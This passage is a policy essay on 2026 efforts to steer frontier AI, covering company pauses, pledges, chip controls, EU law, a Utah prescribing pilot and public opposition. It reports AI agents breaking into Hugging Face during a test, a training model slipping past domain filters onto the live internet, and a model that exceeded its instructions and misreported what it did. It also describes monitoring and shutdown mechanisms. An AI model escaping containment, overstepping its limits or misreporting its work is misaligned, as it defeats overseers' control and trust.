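| Data centres | Before companies borrow and build | Sunk money, and investors with more to lose |
| Reliance on scaling | While other methods still have researchers and funding | Staff and buildings suited only to very large training runs |
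| Firms and users | Before firms redesign jobs around AI | Lost skills and dependence on agents |

Some of these opportunities recur. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and contracts expire, so a government that misses one chance to encourage a second supplier will get another. Early action is most urgent where the chance may not return. Restoring a profession that has stopped training beginners is much harder than renegotiating a cloud contract. To guard against such a loss, a hospital could require its doctors to practise diagnosis without AI, which would take little more than their time.

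## What attempts to steer frontier AI have changed

Deliberate attempts to steer frontier AI are recent. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, the first parts of the European Union's AI Act took effect in February 2025, and OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Some of the resulting changes lasted and others did not, and some activity moved elsewhere. Only a few attempts altered the direction of the technology as well as its pace. Some of the people behind these attempts wanted to slow AI down, while others wanted to keep it away from a rival or spread it faster.

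### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI saw early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It wanted time to secure its research computers and extend its monitoring.

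The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. However, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating led to stronger safeguards but did not prevent the release. OpenAI began a phased rollout two days later, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the company's claim that it had overtaken Anthropic's best models. Outsiders cannot tell how much earlier Astra would have appeared without the pause.

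The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the pause did. The company put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, a fully monitored workload gets through only about 83% as much work (1 ÷ 1.2), the equivalent of losing two months a year. OpenAI does not monitor everything this way, so the real loss is smaller, but it would still be about 17 days a year if the overhead applied to only a quarter of its computing.

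OpenAI's second pause followed another accident. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the domain name filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

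OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and barred it from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described a mechanism that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is much faster than the August rules, which allowed half an hour for an alert and another half hour for staff to rule out a false alarm, but the 35 seconds start only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to act.

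OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after tests in which the model exceeded its instructions and sometimes misreported what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The cancellation cost the company less than withdrawing from the market would have, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. By the end of November, customers had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

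Both pauses ended within weeks, but the stricter rules were still in place in December. There is no sign that the work moved to another company, though Anthropic did not stop. It said its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Development changed direction slightly, because OpenAI now trains its models under tighter containment and wants written safety arguments before training continues. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "aspirational", and the company is still building increasingly capable general-purpose models.

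In Haff's power-grid argument, other people overrule the operator who switches off the current, but nobody overruled OpenAI's managers, who restarted training themselves once they thought it was safe enough. The transition model explains the timing of the pauses better, because the accidents gave managers a reason to accept drawbacks they had not accepted before. A defender of Haff could still call the pauses maintenance, since they repaired the system so it could keep growing. Neither pause is strong evidence about whether a company could stop for a year against its investors' wishes.

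### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic had promised much stronger restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the more flexible policy that replaced this one on 24 February 2026. Anthropic never announced a pause in the 29 months that the pledge lasted.

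An Anthropic executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now gave little weight to any laboratory's safety commitments.

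Anthropic's decision is good evidence that competition limits which choices can last. It does not prove that Anthropic had no choice, since a company that wants to keep developing AI has an incentive to say that its rivals forced it to. OpenAI's pauses later that year also showed that stopping briefly was commercially possible. But a pledge to stop for as long as necessary is far more expensive than a two-week stop, and nobody has tested whether a leading developer could afford to keep such a pledge.

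The replacement still requires some disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. METR's criticism of the August risk report shows that outsiders can now challenge the company's reasoning in some detail. By July, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it means that outsiders cannot count on any particular promise.

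### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued all four companies. They argue that an agreed slowdown breaks antitrust law and makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

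The subscribers object to rival companies privately agreeing to slow down. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. If a court accepted their argument, companies could still slow down alone, though they would lose ground to competitors, but they would need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei had already asked the US government to "at least enable" talks between the companies.

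The suit has not shown that anyone slowed down or that the companies made a binding agreement. Four executives can endorse an idea in public without coordinating. The suit could still make company lawyers more cautious about joint safety work. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might remove much of the legal risk without allowing the companies to fix prices.

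The suit partly fits what Haff would expect, since customers are defending a service they pay for. But the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety, so the plaintiffs are not simply asking for faster AI. The suit is easier to explain with the transition model. Antitrust law was written to stop companies from conspiring against their customers, and it now also hinders an agreement that might protect people who are not customers.

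On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the plan does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

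OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it had eight equally likely choices. Regulators would find a single number convenient, but the score depends on the test text. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore need other tests alongside it.

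Chatham House, a London think tank, considers binding international limits nearly impossible for now. It argues that the United States does not want to constrain its industry and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but inspectors could check chips and electricity use without seeing the weights. Chatham House also thinks a durable agreement may come only after a crisis, which is roughly what the transition model predicts. The incidents at OpenAI led one company to change its rules, but they had not produced an international limit by December.

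### American chips and Chinese data centres

The United States controls the export of advanced chips to slow China's AI development, not AI development in general. In September 2022, shortly before the first broad controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The controls cover finished AI chips and some of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make their own.

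The controls have lasted for four years but have changed many times. Nvidia responded to the first version by designing slightly weaker chips for China, which Washington restricted in 2023. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of those chips to train a model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025. That year, Washington blocked another chip made for China, allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue, and then said Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip on similar terms. A company planning a data centre in China would have had trouble predicting what it could legally buy two years later.

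Some of the activity moved, with Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries and smugglers bringing restricted chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips arrived illegally in 2024. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. Chinese buyers, including DeepSeek, also turned to Huawei's chips.

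Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) gives an idea of the result. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. It says China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

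The gap between the two sites is large, but the comparison does not establish how much of it the controls caused. Without them, Horinger might have had 10% of Colossus 2's capacity, which would mean they made little difference, or 70%, which would mean they caused most of the gap. The United States was already ahead in 2022, and Chinese authorities have themselves discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips. Two sites are a poor guide to national totals, because a country can spread its chips across many smaller buildings. Capacity also does not measure what the models can do, since a developer with fewer chips has more reason to use them efficiently.

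A better estimate would compare how fast Chinese computing power grew before and after each change in the rules, and would include chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Even that would be difficult, because companies stockpile chips when they expect new restrictions. For now, it is reasonable to think the controls slowed China's largest projects, since Huawei lacks chips, but nobody can say by how much.

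The controls are a poor test of Haff's model. He would expect resistance to a limit on the whole system's resources, but the controls may barely change the total, because Nvidia can usually sell the chips it cannot sell in China to buyers in America or the Gulf states. The transition model better fits what happened inside China. American restrictions and Chinese policy gave Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips, although American officials did not intend this. If Huawei eventually catches up, the controls will have had a more lasting effect on the direction of China's chip industry than on its pace.

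### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, but it also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. It applies to any such model sold in the Union, so developers cannot avoid the rules by training elsewhere. Its obligations take effect in stages.

| Starting date | Main obligation |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring and recognising employees' emotions |
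| August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable ones also test for serious risks and report incidents |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices |

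The last two dates are postponements. The Union had planned to apply the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 and those on products a year later. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states' governments backed the new dates in 2026. The postponed rules cover many of the uses most likely to affect ordinary people, such as companies using software to reject job applications.

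Chatham House describes a European shift from safety towards competitiveness, which it attributes to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the desire for growth. France and Germany had lobbied to weaken the duties on general-purpose models before the Act passed. This fits the transition model's account of established firms and their political allies. It also resembles what happened to Germany's nuclear phase-out, which a later government overturned after the utilities lobbied against it.

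The rules for developers have had some effect on what companies write down. Most major AI companies agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice for complying with them, though Meta refused. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the European code and California's law on frontier AI. But it says that OpenAI's older internal framework remains the foundation, which suggests that European law has mostly led to documentation of existing practices rather than changes to them.

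According to GovAI, company policies such as Anthropic's have also shaped legislation, serving as a foundation for the European Act and for laws in California and New York. Once a law requires such documents, a company cannot simply stop publishing them, but it can still rewrite them. California's law requires developers to publish and justify any major change, but it does not require them to keep a promise to pause.

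The timing of the rules is a bigger weakness. OpenAI's framework mainly covers models the company has released, and applies to internal use only in some cases. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. A law that applies mainly once a product reaches customers would have come too late to prevent either incident.

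Chatham House also compares the €1 billion it says the Union set aside for enforcing and implementing the Act with an estimated $527 billion of investment by the largest cloud companies in 2026. Regulators do not need to build data centres, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. They do need expert staff and access to the models. Without these, as Chatham House notes, they must rely largely on what developers tell them.

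### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried steering on a much smaller scale. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and similar products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

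Utah aims to let AI into medicine under supervision, which speeds up deployment. This is a niche in the transition model's sense, because the state has suspended some ordinary rules for one company while doctors and officials learn from the results. The arrangement cannot easily move elsewhere. A patient in Nevada can ask a chatbot about acne, but a pharmacy there will not accept the chatbot's answer as a prescription.

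The stages are sensible, though the numbers are small. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for a drug that can kill. A good result in this pilot would therefore be weak evidence for letting AI prescribe more dangerous medicines.

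After two months, it is too early to say whether the arrangement will last. It changes the direction of medical practice by transferring a decision from a doctor to a machine, but so far only for one mild condition in one state. Haff could easily explain the pilot, since it adds a service instead of restricting one. But the details of supervision matter a great deal to patients, and his model is no help in choosing them.

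### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence work.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic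 asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic kept its limits but did not get the military to accept them. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so some of the work could move to them. At the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the military's classified networks and said the agreement included similar limits. If those limits are effective, OpenAI's contract restricts the military in much the way Anthropic wanted. Outsiders can't easily check whether they are, since the use of the models is secret.

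Anthropic's managers, Pentagon officials and judges made the important decisions in this episode, and the appeals judges split two to one. This fits Melman's remark that people are captives only of other people better than it fits the conclusion a determinist might draw, that a powerful technology will reach whoever wants it. The episode is also a problem for the idea that governments will restrain deployment if developers do not, because a government may be the customer that most wants fewer restrictions.

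The transition model explains this reasonably well because it treats states as participants with their own interests rather than as neutral referees. Haff would expect an organisation that depends on a technology to work around a supplier that withholds it. Both accounts are plausible, so the dispute gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Voters and neighbours

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. These figures show broad support for some kind of restraint, but they do not show how much people would give up to get it, since people who think AI is moving too fast may still use chatbots.

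In the November elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI probably did not decide many races, apart from some local contests and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation is much more likely than before. The elections have not yet changed what AI companies must do, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. President Trump can also veto its bills.

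Local opposition to data centres has had more immediate results. Between May 2024 and March 2025, Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opponents had helped to block and $46 billion that they had helped to delay. These figures use the value of announced projects, some of which might have failed anyway, and not all data centres are for AI.

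In two cases from 2025, developers kept pursuing data centres after opponents won. In August, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use much less water and went ahead with the site outside the city limits. In October, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another one nearby.

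Tucson's residents changed the design of a data centre but did not prevent it. Caledonia's residents kept one off a particular site, and the company looked elsewhere. Haff's picture of a grid rerouting current around a break fits both cases quite well. Such opposition is still useful, because using less water matters in a desert and a delay can be expensive for a company racing its rivals. If enough towns refused, companies might also run out of good sites, particularly where the grid is already short of capacity. A national law, which town councils cannot pass, could apply the same pressure everywhere.

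### Deployment compared with development

| Attempt | Did it last? | Did the activity move? | Direction or pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Weeks, though the new safeguards remain | No sign of it | Mostly pace |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | 29 months | Never tested | Neither, since no pause followed |
| US chip controls | Four years, with reversals | Partly, to Huawei's chips and data centres abroad | Probably pace in China, and the direction of its chip industry |
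| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk rules postponed | Little sign of it | Mostly documents so far |
| Utah's pilot | Two months so far | Unlikely | Direction, on a tiny scale |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic kept them, the Pentagon rejected them | Partly, to other suppliers | Unclear |
| Opposition to data centres | Some projects stopped | Often | Sometimes design, more often pace |

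This record gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to concentrate on deployment. Utah could set detailed conditions for an AI prescriber because it already controlled who may prescribe medicine. The regulator could also still observe the activity. But Europe postponed its most important deployment rules before they began to apply, and the Pentagon punished a developer for asking for limits. Governments are better placed to steer deployment than development, but they won't necessarily steer it towards caution.

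Efforts to steer development produced faster results in 2026, mainly because a few managers could stop work without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI halted work within days of the September incident and changed its rules within weeks. The same managers decided when to resume, how much to tell the public and whether the repairs were good enough. A government could have required more evidence, but in September none appears to have had both the information and the authority to do so.

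None of these attempts has visibly slowed frontier AI as a whole. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and both of OpenAI's pauses fell within that period. The estimate doesn't show how the pauses affected OpenAI, but it suggests that short pauses by one developer are too small to affect the overall pace.

Deployment rules cannot replace oversight of development, because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that companies had not released. Oversight of development is not enough on its own either, since a safely trained model can still do harm if a hospital or army uses it badly.

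The record is also too short to show which changes will last. The chip controls have existed for four years, the AI Act's first obligations for less than two, and OpenAI's current containment rules for about two months. As with Germany's nuclear phase-out, an early verdict could easily be wrong. The next useful evidence will include how the new Congress votes in 2027, whether Europe keeps to its December 2027 date, and what OpenAI does the next time a safety problem threatens an important release.
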